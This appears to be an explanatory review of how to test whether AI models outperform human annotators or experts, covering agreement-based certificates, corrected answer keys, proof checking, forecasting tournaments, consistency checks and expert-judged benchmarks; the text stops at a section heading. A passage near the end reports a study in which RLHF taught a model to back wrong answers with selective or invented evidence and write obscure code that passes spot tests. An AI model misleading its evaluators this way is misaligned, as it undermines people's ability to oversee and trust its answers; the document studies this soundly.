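Xu and colleagues assume that *q* is at least as large as *c*, meaning that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as to repeat the mistake. The model's accuracy is then at least *L*, so an ordinary score against human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy.

### A worked example

Five annotators label a set of items, and any two of them agree 60% of the time. There are 25 pairs, of which five are self-pairs, so

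*U* = √[(5 × 1 + 20 × 0.6)/25] = √0.68 ≈ 0.825

A model that agrees with the majority on 88% of the items clears this ceiling by 5.5 percentage points.

The margin could still be due to chance in which items the test contains. Xu and colleagues allow for two kinds of bad luck: the sample may understate the annotators' agreement or overstate the model's. They divide the margin into an allowance for each, *t*ᵤ and *t*ₗ, and for *N* items calculate

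confidence = 1 − exp(−2*Nt*ᵤ²) − exp(−2*Nt*ₗ²)

The simple method sets *t*ᵤ to half the margin, here 0.0277, which leaves *t*ₗ = 0.88 − √(0.68 + 0.0277) ≈ 0.0388. With 1,000 items, the confidence is 1 − 0.216 − 0.050, or about 73%. With 5,000, it is above 99.9%. Dividing the margin optimally would raise the 1,000-item figure to about 83%. None of these figures accounts for the chance that an assumption is false, and adding more items does not reduce that chance.

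### When copying looks like superiority

The first assumption, that annotators tend to be right about the same items, is plausible because some items are easy for everyone. Only the tighter version of the ceiling needs this assumption. The version with self-pairs holds without it, because if a fraction *s* of the annotators are right about an item, at least *s*² of the pairs agree on it, and the average of *s*² over all items is at least the square of the average of *s*.

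The certificate therefore depends mainly on the second assumption. In the version of the paper published in 2023, Xu and colleagues call it mild because even random guessing satisfies it, since a guess is as likely to be the true answer as any particular wrong one. But a model trained on human labels doesn't make mistakes at random. In an extreme case, a program that has memorised the majority's labels would agree with the majority 100% of the time, so the method would certify it as perfect however many mistakes the majority had made.

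A model can also violate the assumption without having seen the test. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Everyone gets 700 of them right. The other 300 involve a common misconception, and each of five annotators independently has a 20% chance of answering each one correctly. A model trained on the answers of many similar people learns to give the most common answer to every question.

| Quantity | Value | Can anyone observe it? |
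|---|---|---|
| Average annotator's accuracy | 76.0% | No |
| Model's accuracy | 70.0% | No |
| Agreement between two annotators | 90.4% | Yes |
| Ceiling for the average annotator | 96.1% | Yes |
| Model's agreement with the majority | 98.3% | Yes |

The model is six points less accurate than the average annotator, but it exceeds the ceiling by two points. With 20,000 questions of this kind, the method would give about 99% confidence that the model is better.

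A certificate can still hold if the model copies some of the majority's mistakes. In the worked example, suppose the questions are yes-or-no and that, when the majority is wrong, the model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time. If the majority is wrong on about 10% of the items, the model's accuracy is 4 points below its score, or 84%, which is still above the ceiling. If the majority is wrong on about 20%, the model's accuracy is 80% and the certificate no longer holds.

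Estimating how much a model copies requires some true labels, including for items where the model and the annotators agree. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviews 46 items on which GPT-4o or o3-mini disagreed with the human labels. Many of the apparent model errors were annotator errors, and correcting them would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. The paper calls that conclusion premature, because the models and annotators could both have been wrong on items that nobody reviewed.

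### Tests with known answers

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers: naming the most common colour and naming the most common shape in an image of 20 to 40 coloured shapes. For each task, they generated 100 images and recruited ten people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label them. The annotators' average accuracy was 83.6% on colours and 54.2% on shapes. When one annotator was right, another was right 85.0% of the time on colours and 58.6% on shapes. These rates are slightly higher than the averages, as the first assumption requires.

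The team also trained a stronger model on 512 generated images and a weaker one on 128. When the majority of annotators named the wrong colour, both models were right every time. When the majority named the wrong shape, the stronger model was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. Those percentages could come from as few as 19 images, but they satisfy the second assumption.

The method correctly certified the stronger model with more than four annotators for colours and more than six for shapes. The weaker model was only slightly better than people at colours, and the floor on its accuracy stayed too close to the ceiling on human accuracy to show a clear advantage.

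A program made these models' training images and recorded every object in them, so the labels were presumably correct and the models had no human mistakes to copy. The experiment supports the mathematics, but it doesn't test the second assumption for models trained on human labels.

### Results on language tests

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to two established language datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) task is to judge how positive or negative a text is, using either five categories or two. The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the highest-scoring model they considered for each test.

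| Test | Items | Labels per item | Ceiling with self-pairs | Ceiling without self-pairs | Model's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five categories | 2,210 | 3 | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| SST, two categories | 1,821 | 3 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% (StructBERT) |
| SNLI | 10,000 | 5 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% (SemBERT) |

StructBERT and SemBERT, two language models from around 2020, scored above both versions of the ceiling. Using the simple way of dividing the margin and the ceiling without self-pairs, Xu and colleagues report 99.97% confidence for SemBERT and 47% for StructBERT. With the full ceiling, SemBERT's confidence falls to about 58%, and the formula gives a negative number for StructBERT, which means the data provide no certificate for it.

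The tighter ceiling is defensible for these datasets because the annotators came from a large pool. If items were assigned to annotators at random, the tighter ceiling applies to the average member of the pool, even if some members are much better than others.

The second assumption is the more serious problem. Models for these tasks usually learn from human labels collected in much the same way as the test labels, and they can pick up annotators' habits, such as using "not" in false statements. Nobody had true labels for SST or SNLI, so nobody could measure how often the models repeated the majority's mistakes. The two models agreed with human labels remarkably well, but the results don't establish that the models were superhuman.

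### What corrected labels reveal

Researchers can test the second assumption by correcting an old answer key and scoring the same answers again. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, did this for a test in which a system must choose the dictionary sense of a word in context, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. An earlier team had already corrected the original labels once. Three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 of the labels that remained suspicious. Their verdicts changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. No system changed its answers between the columns of this table:

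| System | Original labels | Earlier correction | Lexicographers' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

If the corrected labels are true, the first three systems were at least as accurate as their original scores. SANDWiCH, a specialised system trained on labelled examples, was less accurate than its original score. It must therefore have broken the assumption by repeating the original labels' mistakes more often than it gave the right answer in those cases. The original labels also ranked it above GPT-5.5, which is ten points more accurate by the corrected labels.

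The corrections somewhat favour GPT-5.5. The lexicographers saw an item only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with its label, so any mistake that GPT-5.5 shared with the labels probably remained. Claude Fable 5 came out after this selection and gained 3.3 points from the last correction, which suggests that the gains aren't limited to GPT-5.5. But the two models could still share mistakes with each other and with the labels.

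Philippov and colleagues also found evidence that systems learn mistakes from their training labels. GPT-5.5 relabelled a training set of 226,036 examples and disagreed with the human label on 21% of them. They then retrained BEM, an older system, on the new labels and changed nothing else. Its score on the previously corrected test, which the relabelling did not affect, rose from 77.2% to 83.3%.

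A model may copy a test's mistakes much more often than similar models do. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a statistical method to flag labels that were probably wrong. One leading reward model agreed with the flagged labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. If all the flagged labels are wrong, that model was right on at most 22% of those items. Land considers the pattern consistent with contamination, in which test answers get into the training data, or with excessive tuning to the benchmark. Either would make a certificate for that model worthless.

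### Agreement as a shortcut

Researchers often compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, which is a weaker test. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a model agreed with three human annotators 95.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. The full ceiling for three such annotators is about 97.5%. The model might agree with their majority more than 95.7% of the time, but the published comparison doesn't show that it is more accurate than the annotators.

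*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a model that grades images. The model matched the majority of four annotators on 67.9% of the images, while two annotators agreed with each other on 57.6%, which puts a ceiling of about 82.6% on the annotators' accuracy. The paper claims only that replacing the model with a fifth person wouldn't make the grading more reliable, which is a separate question from whether the model is more accurate. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical procedure for deciding when replacing human annotators with a model is justified. A model that scores below the ceiling isn't necessarily worse than people, because the ceiling may be far above their real accuracy.

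### Estimates that need stronger assumptions

Other researchers estimate accuracy directly instead of bounding it. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel planning, assumes that annotators make independent mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong answers. If each is right with probability *r* and there are *K* possible answers, two annotators agree with probability

*r*² + (1 − *r*)²/(*K* − 1)

With three possible answers and observed agreement of 71.7%, the annotators' estimated accuracy, *r*, is 83.9%. By the same reasoning, the model's 60.3% agreement with people gives it an estimated accuracy of 68.9%, so it appears to be less accurate than the annotators. The method would overestimate people's accuracy if they shared a misconception, because shared mistakes also raise agreement.

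*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates a model's accuracy from known human error rates. Suppose that checkers accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If they accept 76% of a model's answers, its true accuracy is (0.76 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 80%. This requires that someone has measured the checkers' error rates and that those rates hold for this model's answers. Checkers who usually catch clumsy mistakes may accept a stronger model's more plausible ones. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) estimates each person's error rates without true labels, using several people's labels for the same items, but it assumes that those labels tend to be correct.

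Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use specialists who can rule out an answer even when they don't know the right one. For a question with *K* options, the method picks an option at random and asks its specialist whether it is correct. A cardiologist might reply that an illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. If the model avoids the ruled-out option on a share *w* of such questions, its estimated accuracy is

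(*K* − 1)*w* − (*K* − 2)

The formula works because a wrong answer has a one in *K* − 1 chance of being the option the specialist ruled out. With four options and *w* = 0.95, the estimated accuracy is 85%. Ruling out one option gives less information than a full answer, so at this accuracy the method needs about 3.4 times as many questions for the same precision. With 1,000 ruled-out options, the guaranteed 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, although the actual error will usually be smaller.

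This method can evaluate a model that knows more than any one specialist, without using a majority vote. It still relies on the specialists as a group, because the one responsible for the correct option has to recognise it. If every specialist rules out the true answer to a question, the method cannot credit the model for finding it.

### What a certificate leaves out

Even a valid certificate compares the model only with the average annotator. Suppose that one of five annotators is always right, the other four are each independently right 72% of the time, and no two ever make the same mistake. Pairs of the five agree 60% of the time on average, which gives the same ceiling as in the worked example. Their average accuracy is about 78%, so a model that is right 88% of the time beats the average annotator but not the best one. The certificate would also not compare the model with experts who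 took no part in the labelling.

The method also does not compare the model with a committee. If all five annotators were right 77.5% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 92% of the time, while the certificate guarantees only 88% for the model. Comparing the two requires true labels or a separate source of evidence, because the majority label is the committee's own answer and cannot also be the standard for judging it.

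Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels where possible, and preferably using more annotators than there are possible answers. They warn that annotators who collude could also invalidate the assumptions. Their method applies to questions with one correct answer, but a question with several can be split into yes-or-no questions.

Some questions, including some that doctors disagree about, have no single true answer. Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers review dictionary senses, and all three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the items. Agreement rose to 63.1% when the team merged senses that differed only slightly, so many of the disagreements were about overly fine dictionary distinctions. If two senses are equally defensible, neither the annotators nor the model has a true accuracy for the bounds to describe.

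## How can answers be tested when nobody knows the right one?

To certify a model against annotators, researchers need people who can at least attempt the questions. On whether an unproved theorem is true or who will win next year's election, nobody's label is very reliable. Researchers can still test a model's answers to such questions, but the tests vary greatly in what they prove and which subjects they cover.

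### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the strongest test, a proof checker such as Lean. It verifies that every step of a proof follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or whether any mathematician understands it. The test therefore works even when nobody knows beforehand whether the theorem is true.

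This guarantee depends on a small part of Lean called the kernel, which rechecks every proof produced by the tools that help people and models find proofs. A bug in those tools therefore can't let a false proof through. A bug in the kernel could, so people can also run an important proof through a separately written checker. They also need to check what the proof assumes, because Lean allows an author to fill a gap with the word "sorry" or add a new axiom, and either can hide the hardest step. One command lists the axioms a theorem depends on and reveals any such gap.

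It is harder to check that the formal statement means what people intended. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose someone writes it for Lean as "for every number *n*, there are different primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *n*, with *p* − *q* ≤ 2". This is wrong because Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so a smaller number minus a larger one is 0. The primes 11 and 101 meet the condition, for example, because 11 − 101 is 0. The error is easy to miss because two different primes larger than 2 are always at least 2 apart, so the condition seems to require a difference of exactly 2. A model could prove this version in a few lines, and Lean would correctly accept the proof, but it would not prove the twin prime conjecture.

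Leaving out a condition can also turn a true theorem into a false statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If the translator forgets "positive", Lean will accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a disproof.

People guard against such mistakes by reading the statement and every definition it uses, and by proving simple facts that should hold if the definitions are right. Two people can also translate the problem separately and check in Lean that their versions are equivalent. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so experts can make these checks even for the very long proofs that models produced in 2026.

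The same method works for software when someone can write down exactly what a program should do. A proof can establish that a sorting program always returns its items in ascending order. But if the specification doesn't also require the program to return the same items it received, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Most questions outside mathematics and software can't be stated this exactly, so a proof checker can't check their answers.

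### Waiting for the outcome

Nobody knows the right answer to a question about the future, but everyone may know it later. Forecasters usually answer with a probability, and the Brier score measures how far their probabilities were from what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability given to event *i*, *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

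Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, another gives 80%, and it rains on seven of them. The first forecaster's score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The second's is 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22, which is slightly worse. The second forecaster did better on the seven wet days, but the larger errors on the three dry days outweighed that. On average, forecasters get their best score by giving the probability they believe.

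The difference between these scores is small compared with the effect of luck on the score for any one forecast. If the true chance of rain is always 70%, the expected gap between the two forecasters becomes statistically significant at the 95% level after about 320 independent days. Real tests often need more questions than that, because the outcomes of questions about the same election or war tend to be correlated.

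Forecasting tests score a model against actual outcomes instead of expert labels, which can include the experts' mistakes. Such a test can therefore show that a model is better than everyone, but only on the kind of question it includes. A good record on questions that resolve within three months is weak evidence about forecasts for 2040.

### Models against expert forecasters in 2026

AI systems have quickly caught up with good human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test. Parity here means that the difference between them was not statistically significant. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but had written only a year earlier that the best language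 models could not compete with the best people.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has pitted a team of bots against a team of its professional forecasters since 2024. Its scores are based on the logarithm of the probability each side gave to the actual outcome, rather than on Brier scores. A negative score means the professionals did better. The results are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

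| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap between the professionals and the bots is tiny, but the test could easily have missed a larger one. The p-value of 0.935 implies a 95% interval from roughly 6.5 points in the professionals' favour to 6 points in the bots' favour. That range rules out a lead as large as the professionals had in early 2025, but it doesn't show that the two sides are equal.

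The bot team consisted of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots did worse, scoring −12.08, presumably because the weaker bots diluted the good forecasts. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

Alexander (2026) makes a stronger claim in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. He cites ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. On 20 August, with the summer cup still under way, a bot led with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621, and de Neufville counted five AI agents in the top ten. But first place in a tournament with many entrants depends partly on luck. Together with Wilson's results, these standings are better evidence that AI forecasters match top humans than that they beat them.

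Most of the leading systems are specialised ones that forecasting start-ups build by adding software around a language model. Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. He also lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, as an unsolved problem. Waiting can't fully settle such a question, because if the Democrats win, nobody will see what the market would have done had they lost.

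### Contradictions in chess

Some forecasts can be tested before the outcome is known. If a model gives a 50% chance that Argentina will win the World Cup and a 40% chance that it will get through the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, because a team can't win without getting through. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalized this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then check whether the model's answers are related in that way. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which.

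They first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays far better than any person. People can see that it wins, but they can't reliably judge its evaluation of a single position. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Fluri and colleagues used four checks:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the rating.
- Playing the move that Leela recommends should not change the rating much either.
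- Swapping White's and Black's positions should leave the rating the same for the player to move.
- Rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.

The first three checks each used 400,000 positions from a database of games, and the last used 200,000 generated positions without pawns. The table gives the share of positions where the ratings differed by more than a given amount.

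| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the distance between a certain loss and a certain win. Such failures were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. The rates in the first row are not directly comparable with the others. For each of those positions, Fluri and colleagues compared several versions of the board and recorded the largest difference, so there were more chances to find a large one. Those positions were also artificial, with four random pieces besides pawns on each side.

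Some of the mistakes would matter in a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that let White force checkmate. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%.

More computation helped only gradually. When Leela examined eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for positions with inconsistent ratings found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Stockfish, a superhuman program with a different design, also failed some checks of every type.

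Leela is still better than people at chess, as its results against opponents show, and people contradict themselves too. Consistency checks are useful because experts can't grade Leela move by move, and the checks find particular mistakes that no human expert would have known to look for.

### Contradictory forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues then tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

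| What should hold | Example | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | Whether women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | Whether one variety's share of banana exports will fall below half | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can move in only one direction | The men's 100-metre world record in successive years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
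| Conditional probabilities fit together | The chance of A if B happens, and of B if A happens | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last check uses Bayes' rule, under which *P*(A given B) × *P*(B) must equal *P*(B given A) × *P*(A), since both are the chance that A and B happen together. Suppose a model puts *P*(A) at 40%, *P*(B) at 20%, *P*(A given B) at 60% and *P*(B given A) at 10%. The first product is 0.12 and the second is 0.04, so the model has given the same event two different probabilities.

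GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check except this one. But the scoring partly explains why the rates are so high. Fluri and colleagues take the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the threshold of 0.2. On the check with opposite events, the two probabilities had to be off by 20 percentage points to reach it.

When the team asked the same question four times, random variation in the models' answers accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

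Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together reduced its strong violations on that check from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule, although the Bayes' rule increase was only five of 51 cases. A developer who trains a model to pass one consistency check therefore can't assume that it will pass others, and passing the check used in training becomes weaker evidence.

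Legal decisions are also hard to grade, because when a judge refuses bail, nobody learns what the suspect would have done if released. But even people who disagree about who deserves bail would almost all agree that a worse criminal record shouldn't help a suspect get it. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records from Florida, then asked again after making the records clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

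They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. In the 500 cases, rewording a random fact seldom changed the model's decision. Rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings of no violation, but only 7% of its findings of a violation. As in chess, random testing made the model look much more reliable than a targeted search did.

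*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures contradictions in a model's forecasts by how much money a trader could make from them. If a model gives each of two opposing candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. Forecasting systems that were more consistent by this measure also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This makes consistency a useful early indicator of accuracy on questions that won't resolve for years.

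### Consistent and wrong

A model that passes every check can still be useless. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself about opposite events or reworded questions, and it satisfies Bayes' rule because both sides of the equation equal 0.25. A chess program that rates every position as a draw would pass all four chess checks. A more realistic danger is a model with a mistaken but coherent view of the world, such as an economic theory that is wrong throughout.

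Inconsistent answers are more informative than consistent ones, because they set a minimum on the size of the mistake. If a model gives 70% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the two forecasts are 30 points too high in total, so at least one is wrong by 15 points or more. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong by any amount. Fluri and colleagues accept this, and warn against automatically trusting better models that pass simple checks. Consistency checks can therefore show that a claim of superhuman accuracy on individual answers is false, but not that it is true.

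### Questions that nobody had answered

A model that answers an open question correctly has done something that the people who tried had not. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, built a test from such questions. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions on 80 Stack Exchange sites, where people ask each other about subjects from mathematics to mythology, and narrowed them down in three stages:

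1. Simple rules kept questions that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had attracted enough views and votes. This left 33,916.
2. One language model tried to answer each question, and another judged the question and the attempt. They kept questions that were clear, had an objective answer, and seemed hard for both models and experts. This left 7,685.
3. Human reviewers, many with doctoral-level training, chose the final 500.

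Since there is no answer key, other language models screen the answers first. Nie and colleagues call these models validators because they are meant to discard wrong answers, not to prove that an answer is right. In the main version, a model first works out what question the answer seems to address and compares it with the real one. It then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The model makes each judgement three times, and the answer moves on only if all three are favourable.

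To measure how well validators work, the team tested them on 500 answers that various models gave to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with known answers. The published percentages imply that about 65 of these answers were right. The best validator, which combined two models, passed 40 answers, of which 16 were right. Its precision was therefore 40%, about three times that of picking answers at random, but it rejected about 49 of the right answers.

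Nie and colleagues argue that models are better at checking answers than at finding them. OpenAI's o3, for example, answered 20% of questions correctly but correctly judged 65% of other models' answers. This comparison makes the validators look better than they are. When only 13% of answers are right, a program that rejects every answer is correct 87% of the time, while the best validator was correct 85.4% of the time. The gain in precision is better evidence that the validators can tell right answers from wrong ones.

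Models used as simple validators also overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same company. The three-stage version built on o3 largely removed this bias, but model rankings changed unpredictably from one validator to another. So people, including those who first asked the questions, make the final decision.

By 22 September 2025, validators had passed answers to 144 of the 500 questions. People had checked the answers to 91 of these and accepted 10:

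| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| In the test | 500 |
| An answer passed the validator | 144 |
| People checked an answer | 91 |
| People accepted an answer | 10 |

Six of the ten were in mathematics, and the others were in physics, programming, statistics and old computers. Many of the rejected answers cited sources that don't exist, which the validator failed to detect. The success rate may be higher among the unchecked questions than the 11% found among the checked ones, because reviewers can often show that an answer is wrong faster than they can confirm that it is right. All the models in this count are now out of date, so the count is a poor guide to what current models could do.

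An accepted answer is good evidence that a model solved a problem, but it isn't necessarily good evidence that people couldn't. A question may have gone unanswered because no expert saw it, or because nobody had the patience to, for example, identify an obscure novel from half its plot. The method also works only when a person can recognise the right answer. Nie and colleagues note that a proof assistant such as Lean could check some answers more reliably, but they wanted a validator that works across all their subjects.

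### Experts' opinions of research proposals

Some answers can't be proved or soon checked against an outcome. To find out whether a research proposal is good, someone would have to do the research and perhaps wait years to see whether it mattered. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore used experts' opinions to test how well models judge proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Four researchers, from a group of ten with six months to four years of experience in the field, scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other and felt strongly confident about both scores. That researcher's preference is the reference label.

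Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure at 77% by comparing the labels with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 points either way. Its 60% was also the best score among 19 models, and there would be roughly a 40% to 50% chance of at least one scoring that high even if none of their preferences had any connection with the researchers'. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, so luck may not fully explain its score. But when Wang (2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below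 it.

Some models changed their preferences by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. When the team hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

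The human figure is high partly because of how Baig and colleagues chose the pairs. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of preferences, barely better than chance. Discussion and strong confidence together raised this to 68%, and requiring a two-point difference in scores raised it further. Some of the original disagreements came from mistakes, such as misreading a proposal (17%), but others came from different expectations about an experiment's results (23%) or different views of what matters in research (21%). A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had put in enough effort to form a considered opinion.

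### Why such labels can't show better judgement

The 77% measures how often researchers agree, not how often they are right. If one proposal in each pair really is better, all researchers are equally good at spotting it, and their mistakes are independent, the formula from *TripScore* gives each researcher an accuracy of about 87%.

Under these assumptions, a model that always identified the better proposal would match only 87% of the labels, because the other 13% would be wrong. A model that had learned to predict researchers' opinions, including their mistakes, could score higher. So a score of 90% would not show that a model's judgement is better than the experts', and might even show that it is worse.

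A low score is informative only if the experts' opinions are at least somewhat reliable. Fable 5 could have disagreed with the researchers because it was right, but its sensitivity to the order of the proposals makes this unlikely. Baig and colleagues present the test as a measure of how well a model could replace researchers' feedback, and agreement can measure that.

Checking answers against later publications doesn't remove the difficulty. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals based on research up to 2025 and measured how closely these matched what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. Models matched the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. The test has the advantage of using a real outcome, but that outcome is what researchers chose to do, so a model would lose credit for a better idea that nobody pursued.

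Experimental results are a better standard where they are available. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave people and models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each person or model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same AI programmer ran the experiments for everyone so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. The score depended on how well the resulting solution worked and how much computing it took to find, so no expert had to approve of the experiments.

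Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with 2.3 times less computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The test compared it with the best expert attempt at each problem, which is a demanding standard, though some problems had only two experts. This result doesn't contradict the one from TASTE, because choosing which experiment to run next on a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing which problem deserves months of work. But only a test like Sherburn's, where something other than expert opinion determines the score, could have shown a model ahead of the experts.

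### Wrong answers that people approve

Expert opinion becomes less reliable when developers have trained the model to win approval. Suppose a model is right half the time, and expert reviewers approve 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, or 55% overall. Training on their approval then teaches the model to write more persuasively, so that they approve 50% of its wrong answers. The approval rate rises to 70%, although the model is no more accurate, and the share of approved answers that are right falls from 82% to 64%.

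*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found this effect in practice with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems were correct, and the experimenters compared their verdicts with the known answers. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% for the passages and 18% for the programs.

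Without being told to mislead anyone, the model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests people tried. With more time, the reviewers might have caught more errors. But on a question nobody has answered, even an expert with plenty of time may have little to judge by except how convincing the answer is.

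## Has any language model met the goal?

In the autumn of 2026, language models settled several questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Computers checked the proofs, so the results don't depend on whether experts find them convincing. These results are the strongest evidence so far that a language model can outperform people. The goal also requires learning without human supervision, and there is much less evidence of that, because the developers didn't say in their announcements whether these models learned that way.

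The table shows whether each claim holds for the leading cases, with AlphaGo Zero included for comparison. Self-Guided Self-Play is left out because Bailey and colleagues compared it only with other models.

| Case | Better than whom? | Evidence | Human supervision in training | Human help during the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (not a language model) | Top Go professionals | It beat programs that had beaten them | None | None |
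| Guessing bloggers' gender | Five untrained freelancers | 80% accuracy against 60% | None | People set the task |
| 3-SAT algorithm, October 2026 | Everyone who had worked on the problem | Computer-checked proof | Announcement doesn't say | None in finding the core algorithm, according to Anthropic |
| Forced Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Everyone who had worked on the problem | Computer-checked proof | Announcement doesn't say | OpenAI staff chose problems, moved agents and passed ideas between groups |
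| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Everyone who had worked on the problem | Computer-checked proof | Announcement doesn't say | A mathematician supplied the approach and guided the model |

### The 3-SAT algorithm

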